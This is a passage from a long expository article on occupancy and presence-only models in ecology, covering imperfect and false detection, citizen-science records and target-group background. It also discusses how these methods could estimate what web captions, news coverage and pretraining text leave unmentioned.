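| 1.00 | 0.60 at 27%, 0.05 at 73% | 10 | 20 | 70 |

Surveying more ponds wouldn't help. If detection is equal, going from 100 ponds to 10,000 would reduce the standard error of ψ from about 0.08 to 0.008, but the counts would still fit all three versions. ψ is not identifiable from these data unless we know how detection varies.

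The counts do set a minimum for ψ. In these data, ψ times the average of p is 0.2, and ψ times the average of p² is 0.1. An average of squares can't be smaller than the square of the average, so ψ must be at least 0.2² / 0.1 = 0.40. Assuming equal detection gives exactly this minimum as the estimate. *On site occupancy models with heterogeneity* (Hwang, Stoklosa and Chen, 2022) proves more generally that ignoring variation in detection makes the estimate of occupancy too low.

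Link (2003), in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, had found the same problem in studies that estimate a population's size by marking animals, releasing them, and counting how many are caught again. Reasonable models of how catchability varies can predict almost identical data from populations of very different sizes, even in very large samples. Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006), in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models*, replied that the size can be identifiable once the analyst chooses a family of distributions for the capture probabilities. That is mathematically sound, but Link's point was that the data may not be enough to choose between families. Farcomeni and Tardella (2012), in *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities*,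 left the distribution unspecified and found that the estimated undetected share of the population then approaches a lower bound, much like the minimum of 0.40 here.

Royle (2006), in *Site Occupancy Models with Heterogeneous Detection Probabilities*, showed how much assumptions about detection can affect estimates of occupancy. He started from a true occupancy (ψ) of 0.75, with five visits to each site and low, variable detection. Two other models of how detection varied matched the expected data almost perfectly, but one estimated ψ at 0.62 and the other at 0.91. A model that assumed equal detection estimated 0.51, and even with 200 sites a test would have rejected it only about a quarter of the time.

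The same thing happened with real birds. Observers visited 50 stops along a survey route 11 times and found tree swallows at 58% of the stops. Three models that allowed detection to vary fitted these records about equally well, but estimated occupancy at 0.67, 0.78 and 0.92. The blue jay records, however, showed no sign of variable detection, and most of the models gave estimates between 0.72 and 0.75.

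In Royle's calculations, extra visits usually didn't show which model was right. Raising the typical detection probability did help, because the models then agreed more closely on ψ. He concluded that researchers should deal with uneven detection when they plan a survey, by using stricter procedures and recording the conditions that affect detection, rather than rely on a more elaborate model to correct for it afterwards.

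### Is the correction worth making?

Welsh, Lindenmayer and Donnelly (2013), in *Fitting and Interpreting Occupancy Models*, argued that ignoring missed animals can be better than trying to correct for them. Their data came from surveys of 55 patches of Australian woodland surrounded by pine plantations, with two visits per survey. For the yellow-rumped thornbill, a small bird with few records, estimated occupancy varied between 0 and 1, and its relationship with the age of the pines changed direction from survey to survey.

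They then simulated birds that occupied the same share of patches whatever the age of the pines, but were easier to detect where they were more numerous. The model usually found, wrongly, that occupancy rose with the age of the pines. The bias was about as large as when they ignored missed detections. They argued that because nobody can observe the true number of birds, a researcher can't tell from the data whether correcting for missed detections has helped.

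Guillera-Arroita, Lahoz-Monfort and colleagues (2014), in *Ignoring Imperfect Detection in Biological Surveys Is Dangerous*, repeated the simulations with other settings and found an error in the original results. In 120 of 5,000 simulations without the abundance effect, Welsh and colleagues had estimated zero occupancy at every site despite some detections, which can't happen if the software fits the model correctly.

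The table shows some of the new results for two visits. Each number is the average squared difference between estimated and true occupancy, so smaller is better. The "uncorrected" estimate counts every site without a record as empty.

| Simulated detection | Sites | Occupancy model | Uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varies only with the age of the pines | 55 | 0.047 | 0.017 |
| Varies only with the age of the pines | 165 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
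| Also varies between similar patches | 55 | 0.028 | 0.032 |
| Also varies between similar patches | 165 | 0.017 | 0.023 |

So the correction did make things worse in one small sample, where the model's assumptions were true but its estimates were imprecise. It helped slightly under the uneven detection that Welsh and colleagues had chosen. Guillera-Arroita and colleagues considered that choice extreme, because detection probability was below 0.05 in more than a fifth of the occupied patches with the youngest pines and above 0.61 in about another fifth. The model had a clear advantage when the variation was less extreme.

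They also pointed out that an uncorrected estimate can be wrong without any visible sign of it. After two visits, a species would be recorded at about 30% of sites if its occupancy were 0.4 and its detection probability around 0.5, but also if its occupancy were 0.8 and its detection probability around 0.2. Repeat visits can distinguish these two cases, at least if detection doesn't vary too much.

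In a rejoinder, *Adjusting for One Issue while Ignoring Others Can Make Things Worse* (2015), Welsh and colleagues agreed that researchers shouldn't simply ignore missed detections. But they still argued that examples where the correction works don't refute an example where it fails, and that researchers can't tell from their data which case they face.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. For the overall share of occupied sites, the arithmetic of two visits supports the correction. In a large sample without false detections, the estimate that assumes equal detection lies between the raw share and the true share. If 60 of the 100 ponds were really occupied, the model's 0.40 would be too low, but closer than the raw 0.30. The correction is less reliable for comparing places. If detection is more uneven among young pines than old ones, the correction recovers less of what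 observers missed among the young pines, and occupancy seems to rise with age. Surveying more patches would make researchers more confident in this false trend. Leaving out the correction doesn't solve the problem, because the uncorrected records can produce a false trend too.

### Recording animals that aren't there

The examples so far have assumed that every record is correct. *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur* (Miller et al., 2011) cites experiments in which researchers broadcast recorded calls of birds and frogs, and even highly trained observers sometimes reported species that were absent. Repeat visits make this problem worse. If observers wrongly record a species on 5% of visits to empty sites, ten visits will produce at least one false record at about 40% of those sites.

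Royle and Link (2006), in *Generalized Site Occupancy Models Allowing for False Positive and False Negative Errors*, added a false detection probability, q, to the model. The likelihood of a site with y detections in T visits becomes proportional to

ψ × pʸ(1 − p)ᵀ⁻ʸ + (1 − ψ) × qʸ(1 − q)ᵀ⁻ʸ

In their simulations with five visits, the true occupancy was 0.6. The ordinary model, which sets the false detection rate q to zero, estimated it at between 0.69 and 0.82 when q was actually 5% or 10%. The extended model's estimates averaged close to 0.6 but varied widely when there were few sites and p was low.

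Swapping p with q and ψ with 1 − ψ in the extended formula leaves the likelihood unchanged. For example, 80% occupancy with 70% true and 40% false detection fits exactly as well as 20% occupancy with 40% true and 70% false detection. Royle and Link resolve this by assuming that observers record the species more often where it is present.

That assumption doesn't help with another ambiguity in the 100-pond example. If the species occupies all the ponds, the counts fit a detection probability of 0.60 at 27 ponds and 0.05 at the other 73. They fit equally well if it occupies only the 27 ponds and observers wrongly record it on 5% of visits to the rest. So if false detections are possible, the counts are consistent with an occupancy of 27% or 100%, and 0.40 is no longer a minimum.

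Royle and Link met this problem with the ovenbird, a North American songbird. The ordinary model estimated its occupancy at 0.84. The extended model fitted far better and estimated it at 0.43, with a false detection rate of 16.5%. But the ovenbird's call is distinctive, and they found it hard to imagine a well-trained observer making so many mistakes. They suggested that the bird might instead be at nearly all the stops and easier to detect at some than at others. No statistical analysis of these data could distinguish between the explanations, so they relied on what they knew about the bird.

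Alternatively, ecologists can collect a different kind of evidence. *Improving geographically extensive acoustic survey designs for modeling species occurrence* describes models that use confirmed records from some of the sites, or a separate measurement of how often a recording device misidentifies species. In one bat survey, researchers netted bats at some sites and used those captures to estimate the error rate of the sound recordings. Identifications of netted bats can also be wrong, because some species are hard to tell apart in the hand.

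A detection can be false even when the observer identifies the species correctly. *Integrating multiple sign types to improve occupancy estimation for inconspicuous species* reports on pikas, small relatives of rabbits. About 4.3% of the detections by call were false, and ignoring false detections raised the average estimate of occupancy by 9%. Hardly anything else sounds like a pika, so the observers had most likely heard real pikas calling from outside the survey site.

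### Can it work with casual records?

Most wildlife records don't come from planned repeat visits, and many schemes collect only sightings. Researchers can still build detection histories if people have recorded several species at the same place. Dennis, Morgan and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient occupancy model-fitting for extensive citizen-science data*, did this with British butterflies. They counted any butterfly report from a one-kilometre square as a visit and gave a 0 to every species missing from the report. They ignored visits outside a species' flying season and used the number of species reported as a rough measure of how thoroughly the person had looked.

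*Opportunistic citizen science data of animal species produce reliable estimates* used occupancy models to compare trends from casual records of butterflies and dragonflies with trends from standardised surveys, and found them similar. A later paper on insects and weather, *No Evidence of the Effect of Extreme Weather Events on Annual Occurrence*, gives correlations from that comparison for yearly changes. For the rate at which species colonised new sites, the correlation was 0.85 for butterflies and 0.89 for dragonflies. For the rate at which they persisted at existing sites, it was 0.79 for butterflies but only 0.55 for dragonflies.

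Other comparisons have gone less well. Kamp, Oppel and colleagues (2016), in *Unstructured citizen science data fail to detect long‐term population declines*, found that casual records didn't reveal declines of common birds in Denmark. An occupancy model might not have shown them either, because a common bird can become much scarcer without disappearing from many places. If birds are scattered at random with an average of five per site, about 99% of sites are occupied. If the number of birds halves, about 92% still are. Most of the decline would appear in the model as a lower detection probability, which a researcher interested only in occupancy (ψ) would dismiss as a change in the observation process.

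Rare species have too few records for good estimates. *Robustness of simple avian population trend models for semi-structured citizen science data* found that, in a British bird-recording scheme, simple trend models (not occupancy models) were reliable only for widespread and common species, even though the birdwatchers had submitted complete lists.

van Strien, Meijaard and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy estimation of wild species in a palm oil plantation*, tried occupancy models on even less systematic data. More than 400 people, mostly workers on an Indonesian plantation, had noted whatever animals and plants they liked, usually one or a few species per visit. The researchers analysed 23 species of birds, mammals and reptiles. The detection probability ranged from about 0.01 for a bird of prey to 0.26 for a monitor lizard. A typical site had around seven visits a year, which would give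 an 88% chance of recording the lizard at a site where it lived but only a 7% chance of recording the bird. Unsurprisingly, many of the occupancy estimates were imprecise.

The researchers also had to decide when a missing species should count as a 0, since somebody who reports only a flower may have paid no attention to birds. The researchers tried four rules, and the occupancy estimates hardly changed. The strictest rule used only reports from people who had reported birds, mammals and reptiles at some time. The result is reassuring, but the test was fairly mild, because even this rule removed only about 9% of the 0s. All four rules also treated a species missing from a report as one the person had failed to detect on that visit. A worker who saw a common dove every day but never recorded it would therefore have produced the same 0s as a worker who never saw one.

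## Can the same model be fitted to web text and images?

Nothing in the arithmetic of an occupancy model depends on animals. The model needs a list of things that either have some property or don't, and several independent looks at each. Photographs, countries and people can take the place of ponds:

| Wildlife survey | Captioned photographs | News | Facts about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | A photograph | A country in a given month | A person |
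| Species present | It shows a bicycle | A protest took place | The person is left-handed |
| Visit | One person's caption | One news agency's coverage | One independently written page |
| Detection | The caption mentions the bicycle | The agency reports the protest | The page mentions it |

Occupancy (ψ) is then the share of photographs that show a bicycle, and the detection probability (p) is mostly the chance that a writer who could mention the bicycle does so.

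Real replicates exist in a few places. COCO has five captions for each photograph, news agencies cover the same countries, and many people write about the same celebrities. But most images on the web have one caption or none, and the tags on a Flickr photograph usually come only from the person who uploaded it.

Events such as protests raise a further problem because nobody has a list of the ones that went unreported. In *On the Versatility of Capture-Recapture Modeling*, Nichols (2022) explains that occupancy models start from a known number of sites, while capture-recapture models estimate an unknown number of animals. If one agency reports M events, another reports n, and both report m of the same events, the estimated total is n × M / m. Nichols describes a study that applied this approach to Associated Press and Agence France-Presse reports of social conflict in Africa in 2012. The study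 had records of 1,443 events and estimated that the two agencies had captured about 76% of the total.

### Two news agencies as two visits

Dividing the world into countries and months gives a known list of sites. Cook, Blas and colleagues (2016), in *Two Wrongs Make a Right*, did this for state repression in Africa. They asked whether AP, AFP or both had reported any repression in a given country and month. If F is the chance that repression occurred, and α₁ and α₂ are the chances that each agency missed it, then the chance that neither reported it is

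(1 − F) + α₁ × α₂ × F

This is the same sum that MacKenzie and colleagues used for a pond with no detections.

In Cook and colleagues' model, the chance of repression depends on a country's population, wealth and level of democracy. The chance of a missed report can depend on the same things and on how many stories not involving conflict the agency had published about the country. That count measures the agency's effort, like a log of hours walked.

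The analysis covered 1,092 country-months. When the researchers treated every month without a report as peaceful, wealth had no clear relationship with repression (coefficient 0.020, standard error 0.062). With the full model, richer countries had less repression (coefficient −0.292, standard error 0.145). Both agencies missed less repression in countries where they published more ordinary news. Repression is probably more likely to be reported in richer countries, which would have hidden the relationship.

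Using two sources did not produce this change by itself. When the model gave each agency a fixed chance of missing repression, the coefficient for wealth was 0.022, almost the same as without any correction. The result therefore depends on what the researchers assumed affects reporting, and no complete record of repression exists to check it against. In simulations where reporting depended on the same conditions as the events, the full model estimated a true effect of 1 at about 1.01, while the uncorrected analysis estimated it at about 0.60.

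### What is in the picture and what is worth saying

The closest existing case for images is *Seeing Through the Human Reporting Bias*, by Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2016). They wanted to train a program to recognise what a photograph shows, using only captions or tags as labels. An ordinary classifier trained this way learns to imitate the people who wrote the labels, so it reports yellow for a yellow Vespa but not for bananas.

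Their network has two outputs, or heads, for each word. One estimates the chance that the thing is in the picture. The other, the relevance head, estimates the chance that somebody would mention it, both if it is there and if it isn't. Together they give the chance that the word appears in a caption:

chance of the word = chance present × chance of mention if present + chance absent × chance of mention if absent

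During training, the network compares only this combined prediction with the captions. It never sees a list of what the picture really contains.

Misra and colleagues used the 1,000 most common words in COCO's captions and about 80,000 training photographs. They also trained on about 75,000 Flickr photographs with 1,000 common tags. The table shows mean average precision, which is 100 when every photograph with the item ranks above every photograph without it.

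| Test | Ordinary classifier | Presence head | Combined prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO: 1,000 words, checked against captions | 34.0 | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| COCO: 73 objects, checked against full object labels | 63.7 | 66.8 | 66.5 |
| Flickr: 1,000 tags, checked against users' tags | 5.7 | 9.8 | 11.2 |

An ordinary network with as many parameters did no better than the original classifier, so the gains didn't come from size. Much of the gain on COCO's captions disappeared when the relevance head had no access to the image, which suggests that whether people mention something depends on its surroundings. The network learned, for example, that people mention a hat on a cat but not the colour of a pumpkin.

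Only the middle row measures how well the network recognizes what is in a picture. In that row, the presence head closed about a quarter of the gap between the ordinary classifier and one trained on the full labels, which scored 76.3. But the combined prediction, which is supposed to copy people's omissions, scored almost as well, so most of the improvement wasn't specific to the presence head. The near doubling on Flickr shows only that the network got better at predicting tags.

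The measure also depends only on how the probabilities rank the photographs. A program that gave every photograph half the correct chance of showing a bicycle would score the same as one that gave the correct chance. So these results don't establish that the network can estimate how many photographs show bicycles, which is what an occupancy model is for.

### What separates presence from mention?

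Suppose captions mention a bicycle in 30% of street scenes that look alike to the network. Bicycles could be in 30% of these scenes and always mentioned, in 60% and mentioned half the time, or in all of them and mentioned 30% of the time. With one caption per photograph, all three possibilities predict the same data, no matter how many photographs there are.

The network still reaches an answer because of how Misra and colleagues built and trained it. For the first half of training, it treats "mentioned" and "present" as the same, and only then starts to learn the difference. In the main version, the presence head uses a 12-by-12 grid of regions, while the relevance head uses an average over the whole picture. This design assumes that a bicycle looks like a bicycle anywhere but that its importance depends on the scene. The assumption is sensible, but it can't be confirmed from the captions.

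*Spatial Clustering of Citizen Science Data Improves Downstream Species Distribution Models* (2024) notes that ecologists who try to work with single visits face the same concern. Cook and colleagues repeat a textbook's warning that, with a single source, error rates may be "identified theoretically but not in any practical sense".

COCO does have replicates, but Misra and colleagues merged the five captions into one label, so a word that all five people used counted the same as a word that only one used. The separate counts provide evidence of omissions. If one caption mentions a bicycle and only half of the others do, captioners are probably leaving out many bicycles.

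Five captions may still be too few for some objects. With all five combined, the most neglected object appeared in captions only about half as often as in pictures. If every caption were equally likely to mention it, the chance per caption would be about 0.13. MacKenzie and colleagues' warning about low detection applies here, although COCO has far more photographs than their simulations had sites.

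Omissions that everybody shares are harder to correct. Suppose 200 photographs show yellow Vespas and 200 show yellow bananas, among many others with nothing yellow. Each caption has a 60% chance of calling the Vespa yellow and a 2% chance of calling the bananas yellow. With two captions per photograph, we would expect both to say "yellow" in about 72 cases and only one to say it in about 104. The true number of photographs showing something yellow is 400, but an occupancy model with a single detection probability would estimate 213, because it would account for the Vespas that neither caption called yellow but miss nearly all the bananas.

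Letting the detection probability p differ between vehicles and fruit would help if there were enough photographs of bananas. But the few captions that mention yellow bananas may come from unusual pictures, such as ones that also show green bananas. In that case, p would also vary among the banana photographs.

### Similar models from other fields

Dawid and Skene (1979) developed a related model in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* to measure how often people make mistakes when they compile patients' records, even when nobody knows the right answer. Their method uses the current estimates of everyone's error rates to calculate how likely each answer is to be true, then uses those probabilities to update the error rates. It repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change.

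For a yes-or-no question, the model estimates each observer's chance of saying yes when the truth is yes, their chance of saying yes when the truth is no, and how common a true yes is. These correspond to p, q and ψ in Royle and Link's occupancy model with false detections, except that every observer has their own p and q. The main difference between annotations and captions is that an annotator who answers "no bicycle" has considered the question, while somebody whose caption lacks the word "bicycle" may not have. The basic model also ignores differences between items, so in the model a bicycle half hidden behind a bus is as easy to notice as one in the foreground.

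Web text often repeats the same claim. *A Probabilistic Model of Redundancy in Information Extraction* (Downey, Etzioni and Soderland, 2005) treats that repetition as evidence that the claim is true. It compares extracting claims to drawing labelled balls from an urn, where some labels are true and others are errors. A label that comes up many times in a given number of draws is more likely to be true. Like an occupancy model, the urn model uses repetition as evidence, but it estimates the probability that a written claim is true, not how many true claims nobody wrote down.

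Later work on "truth discovery" develops methods for deciding what is true when sources conflict. *A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration* (2012) gives each source separate rates for stating falsehoods and for omitting truths. This is close to an occupancy model with false detections. However, an occupancy model includes the ponds where nobody found anything, while merging databases only considers claims that appear in at least one of them, so it can't recover a truth that they all omit.

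Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, separated mistakes on web pages from mistakes by the software that reads them. They applied their method to 2.8 billion facts that 16 extraction systems had taken from the web. In a small example, five programs read eight pages to find Barack Obama's nationality. Four pages say the United States, two wrongly say Kenya, and two don't say. The programs make mistakes too, so the extractions are tied at 12 for each country.

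The model breaks the tie by weighing each program's output by its reliability. If a program finds most of the claims that are really on a page and rarely invents any, the model gives heavy weight both to what it finds and to what it doesn't. One unreliable program reads "USA" on a page that says Kenya, but three better ones don't, so the model treats that reading as an error. That leaves four pages for the United States and two for Kenya. If each page is 60% accurate and there are ten possible wrong answers, the probability that the United States is correct is 99.5%.

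The part of this model that evaluates the software is essentially an occupancy model with false detections. Each page is a site, each program is a visit, and the model estimates whether the page makes a particular claim. For the pages themselves, Dong and colleagues define accuracy as the chance that a page is right about a fact if it mentions it, so pages aren't penalized for covering little. That suits a measure of trustworthiness, but it leaves out the chance that a writer mentions the fact. The model could therefore correct for a program like Knext that misses mentions of spleens, but not for writers who never mention them.

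### Neural networks and expert checks

Ecologists have also put neural networks inside occupancy models. StatEcoNet (Seo, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2021) uses one network to predict occupancy from features of the site, such as vegetation, and another to predict detection from features of the visit, such as the time of day. It trains both on the same likelihood MacKenzie and colleagues used. For web images, the first network could take the picture as input, and the second could take both the picture and information about the caption writer or the website.

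In simulations with 1,000 sites and ten visits to each, StatEcoNet's estimates correlated with the true probabilities at 0.84 for occupancy and 0.97 for detection. An earlier design with one shared network also reached 0.84 for occupancy, but only 0.004 for detection. That result is a reason to be cautious about the network in *Seeing Through the Human Reporting Bias*, whose two heads share most of their layers, although the designs differ in other ways.

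Seo and colleagues then used records of five bird species from 942 sites in Oregon, each visited three times. The two designs predicted new records about equally well. For the common yellowthroat, for example, they scored 0.383 and 0.376 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Nobody knew the true occupancy of these sites, so predicting new records well does not show that a model has separated presence from detection correctly.

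Checking some of the records gives better evidence. *Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys* (Haucke, Harrell and colleagues, 2026) describes ACORN, a method for choosing which ones to check. A classifier scores each sound recording, or each day of pictures from an automatic camera, for how likely it is to contain the species. ACORN treats a high score as evidence of the species but not as proof. It selects the records predicted to be most informative about where the species lives and what affects its detection, and an expert checks them. After each batch of checks, ACORN updates the model and selects more records.

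The recordings with the highest scores are not always worth checking. Once an expert has confirmed a bird at a site, another clear recording of it there adds little. The most uncertain recordings may not be worth checking either, if the expert already knows whether the bird is present at the site.

The researchers tested ACORN on 50 bird species in sound recordings and 25 species in camera pictures, and compared its conclusions with those of an occupancy model that had an expert label for every recording or camera-day. For sound recordings, the typical species needed at most 60 expert checks to reach the researchers' targets for agreement, compared with 175 when the expert started with the highest scores. They estimate that 60 checks take 10 hours of listening per species, compared with 217 hours for all 1,302 recordings. However, they left out the rarest species, and agreement with a fully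 labelled occupancy model doesn't prove that the occupancy model is right.

For web text, a language model could replace the classifier and label whether each page mentions an attribute. People would then check the labels that matter most. This would correct the software's reading mistakes with little human effort, but it wouldn't show what caption writers leave out. Somebody has to look at the photograph to find out that its caption omits a bicycle.

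### Do web data meet the assumptions?

*Independence.* Copying is probably the most serious problem for text. Suppose one news site reports half of all protests and another copies everything it publishes. Every reported protest appears on both sites, so an occupancy model would estimate that neither site ever misses a protest. Removing identical articles helps, but it leaves rewritten agency stories, which aren't independent reports either. Dong and colleagues noted that methods for detecting copying existed, but extending them to billions of sources was an open problem.

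Weaker dependence between sources may be tolerable. Cook and colleagues simulated sources whose unexplained omissions were correlated, and their method remained the best of the five they compared for correlations between −0.44 and 0.3. Outside that range, other methods could do better. Five strangers who caption the same photograph can't copy each other, but they share habits, such as leaving out that bananas are yellow.

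A photograph never changes, so it meets the closure assumption better than a pond does. Facts about the world do change, so if half the pages about a company name its old chief executive and half name the new one, both may have been right when written. For such cases, Nichols describes occupancy models that group visits into short periods and let a species arrive or disappear between periods. On the web, this would mean grouping pages by the month they describe, which is difficult when pages have no date or stay online unchanged for years.

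Researchers also have to decide which pages describe the same thing. If they take two reports of one protest for two separate protests, the sources will seem to overlap less than they do, and the estimated number of unreported protests will be too high. Mistaking two people with the same name for one person can have the opposite effect, because it creates false overlap between sources.

Web text contains false detections in the form of fiction, jokes, lies and mistakes. Even a simple caption can mislead, as when somebody writes "desert" under a picture of dessert. Estimating the rate of such errors from the text alone runs into the ambiguities that Royle and Link found. *Accounting for Misclassification in Multispecies Distribution Models* (2022) explains that a set of verified records makes these error rates identifiable. Almost anybody can check what a photograph shows, but verifying claims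 about people and events may require an archive or an official register.

Web text violates the assumption of equal detection, because writers describe famous people at much greater length than others, and what they mention depends on the subject. A page about a tennis player is more likely to mention left-handedness than a page about a novelist. A model that allowed only occupancy to differ between professions would underestimate how many novelists are left-handed. Researchers could let detection depend on profession and on how much text exists about each person, much as Cook and colleagues used the number of ordinary news stories. This works less well when the attribute itself attracts attention, as when someone wins an Olympic medal and people write pages about them that mention the medal.

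There may never be enough replicates for facts that everybody takes for granted. If one page in a thousand mentioned that its subject had a spleen, it would take about 1,900 independent pages about a person to have an 85% chance of finding at least one mention. Many of those mentions would probably concern ruptured or surgically removed spleens, so even they would be poor evidence about ordinary spleens.

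### A feasible study

Nobody appears to have fitted an occupancy model to the text used to pretrain a language model, though such a study could exist under another name, as the models for patients' records and news agencies did. Related methods have been applied to web pages. Nichols describes researchers who searched eBay for illegal ivory once a week for eight weeks. They treated each listing like an animal that they might or might not catch, and concluded that many listings had a very low chance of detection.

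COCO would be a good place to start, because its photographs have both captions and object labels. Researchers could fit an occupancy model to the five captions without using the labels, and then compare three numbers for each object: the share of photographs in which any caption mentions it, the model's estimate, and the true share from the labels. They could also fit the model to two captions and see whether it predicts how many more photographs would have the object mentioned once the other three are included. The second test needs no labels, so it would work on other collections, but it couldn't reveal an omission that all five captioners share. To test colours, researchers would have to check a few hundred photographs by hand.

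A test on text needs events with a reliable record that doesn't depend on the news, such as earthquakes, which seismometers register. Each site could be one region in one week, and each visit one newsroom's coverage of that region in that week, with agency stories counted only once. The chance of a report could depend on how much other news the newsroom published about the region. The model would estimate from the articles alone how many region-weeks had an earthquake above a certain strength. The test is whether this estimate is closer to the number in the seismic record than a simple count of the region-weeks with reports.

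Researchers could then repeat the test on an open pretraining corpus that keeps the date and web address of each document. Strong earthquakes attract more coverage than weak ones, so detection would be uneven here too. But an earthquake has a definite time and place, so reports of it are easier to match than reports of most other things. If the model failed even on earthquakes, there would be little reason to trust its estimates in harder cases, such as how many novelists are left-handed.

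## What can be done when only mentions are recorded?

Most of the web lacks the repeated observations that an occupancy model needs, and a typical page doesn't show what its writer noticed but left out. Ecologists call this kind of material *presence-only data* because it records what people saw but not what they looked for and didn't find. Most museum specimens and casual wildlife sightings are also presence-only, so ecologists have had to find ways to use them.

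### Why more records don't help

Let α be the true intensity of a species, meaning how many individuals there are per square kilometre. Let e be the effort, which here includes the chance that somebody who comes across the species records it. The rate λ at which people record species s at place x is then

λₛ(x) = αₛ(x) × eₛ(x)

As with the wolf reports, more records can't show which factor is responsible, because α is not identifiable from λ alone. If we multiply α by any positive function of place and divide e by the same function, λ stays the same everywhere. For example, a cluster of records along a road is equally consistent with a plant that prefers roadsides and with a plant that grows everywhere but is recorded by botanists who prefer roadsides.

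Records of absence would help. *Sample selection bias and presence-only distribution models* (Phillips, Dudík and colleagues, 2009) describes a simulation of an invented species in Ontario, Canada, in which observers sampled the south 50 times as intensively as the north. A model trained on presences and absences came close to the true distribution, because the extra visits to the south produced more absences as well as more presences. Without absences, ecologists usually compare the presences with *background* points, a sample of the conditions available in the region. When these points were drawn at random from the whole province, the predicted map looked little like the true one.

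### Making the effort cancel

Their remedy was *target-group background*. Instead of random points, they used records of similar species that people observe in the same way, such as all birds or all plants. If every species in the group receives the same effort, e(x), we can divide one species' records by the records of the whole group:

λₛ(x) / Σλⱼ(x) = αₛ(x)e(x) / Σαⱼ(x)e(x) = αₛ(x) / Σαⱼ(x)

The effort cancels out, so nobody has to know what it was. This gives the species' share of the group, but the number of individuals is still unknown.

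Suppose botanists record one plant in 10 in a valley but only one in 100 in the hills above it:

| | True number, valley | True number, hills | Records, valley | Records, hills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchids | 200 | 400 | 20 | 4 |
| Daisies | 500 | 300 | 50 | 3 |
| Clover | 300 | 300 | 30 | 3 |

Orchids account for 20% of the valley records and 40% of the hill records, which are exactly their true shares, even though the raw counts make orchids look five times as common in the valley as on the hill.

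Now suppose orchids are twice as noticeable as the other plants, so that people record 40 in the valley and 8 in the hills. Their shares rise to 33% and 57%, both too high. The recorded number of orchids per other plant has doubled in both places, so we would still rank the hills above the valley for orchids, but we would overestimate how common orchids are compared with daisies. If people noticed orchids more readily only in the hills, perhaps because hikers go there to look for them, the shares would be 20% and 57%. Orchids would then seem almost three times as common in the hills as in the valley, when they are really twice as common, and nothing in the records would reveal the mistake.

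The correction can go wrong even when effort is perfectly shared. Warton, Renner and Ramp (2013), in *Model-Based Control of Observer Bias for the Analysis of Presence-Only Data*, describe a species that occupies 20% of the map squares in each of two habitats. The second habitat has twice as many species, so this species' share of the records falls from 50% to 25%, and it seems half as common there. They call this species richness bias. In the orchid example, shares could stand in for numbers because the total was 1,000 plants in both places.

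### Tests against real surveys

Phillips and colleagues also worked out what a model learns if its presences and background have the same bias. For a place with conditions x, the model estimates

1 / (1 + r / P(x))

where P(x) is the probability that the species is present under those conditions and r is a constant. The result rises whenever P(x) rises, so the model ranks places correctly. It doesn't give the probability itself, because r depends on how common the species is overall, and presence-only data can't supply that. The proof also requires that, among places with the same conditions, people are no more likely to visit those where the species lives. A plant that thrives on disturbed ground beside roads would break this rule unless the model included disturbance.

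They tested the method on 226 species from six regions, using separate surveys that had recorded both presence and absence. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a model ranks a random site with the species above a random site without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Target-group background raised the average AUC for all four modelling methods by 0.027 to 0.038, about as much as switching from one of the weaker methods to one of the better ones. The gains were largest where the records were most biased. For the golden-crowned kinglet, a bird found across Ontario but mostly recorded in the populous south, AUC rose from 0.34 to 0.84 with one of the methods.

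Without surveyed absences, the correction would have seemed to make the model worse. When Phillips and colleagues compared the test sites that held each species with random points instead, AUC for the same method was 0.82 without the correction and 0.72 with it. The test sites were concentrated in much the same areas as the original records, so a model scored higher if it predicted where people go.

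There has since been a much larger test. Arens, van Tiel and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, trained models on about 90 million presence-only records of 5,771 plant species. They evaluated the models on 53,336 surveyed plots with full species lists, setting aside a fifth of the plots for tuning. They also described the data for each species with two measures, based on a grid of one-kilometre squares:

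- *Sampling effort* is the share of squares in the species' native range that contain a record of any plant in the dataset.
- *Relative prevalence* is the share of those visited squares that contain a record of the species itself.

The number of squares with a record of a species is the number of squares in its range, multiplied by the share of those squares that people visit and the share of visited squares where someone records the species. A species may therefore have few records because its range is small, because few people visit its range, or because visitors rarely record it. How often visitors record a species depends on both their preferences and how common it is. Arens and colleagues note that observers may prefer to record edelweiss rather than grass, but that edelweiss may also be genuinely rare, and we can't separate preference from rarity using the records alone.

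The choice of background made a large difference. A neural network that covered all the species at once scored 80.1 with random background and 85.5 with target-group background, on the same scale as AUC but multiplied by 100. A mixture of the two scored 84.5. Arens and colleagues had started from a simpler network with mixed background, which scored 83.3, and improved it in four steps. The table shows how many points each step added for different types of species:

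| Step | All species | Sparse sampling, rarely recorded | Sparse sampling, often recorded | Dense sampling, rarely recorded | Dense sampling, often recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge records within each square | +0.7 | +2.4 | +1.2 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Limit the squares sampled per species | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Use a better network | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| Change the background and weights | +1.3 | +1.5 | +1.7 | +0.8 | +1.0 |
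| Total | +2.5 | +4.2 | +3.3 | +1.5 | +1.1 |

Most of the gain in the fourth step came from dropping the random points. The rest came from new weights, which kept heavily recorded species from dominating training. Merging records helped plants in thinly sampled ranges but slightly hurt those in well-sampled ones. The better network added little. The finished model only matched random forests, an older method that fits a separate model to each species, which scored 85.9 with target-group background.

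These scores depend only on how a model ranks places for one species at a time. If people recorded edelweiss twice as readily everywhere, the model would rank places for it in the same order and get the same score. *SAGE* is therefore good evidence that target-group background corrects for where people look, but it doesn't test whether the method corrects for what they prefer to record.

### Which species belong in the group?

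People don't always put the same effort into recording fairly similar animals. *Identifying and correcting spatial bias in opportunistic citizen science data* compared casual sightings in Norway with the locations of animals with tracking devices. Sightings of roe deer and wild reindeer were closer to roads than the tracked animals were, with estimated effects of −0.70 and −0.73. For moose the effect was only −0.03. A target group of all three would make moose seem rarer near roads than they are.

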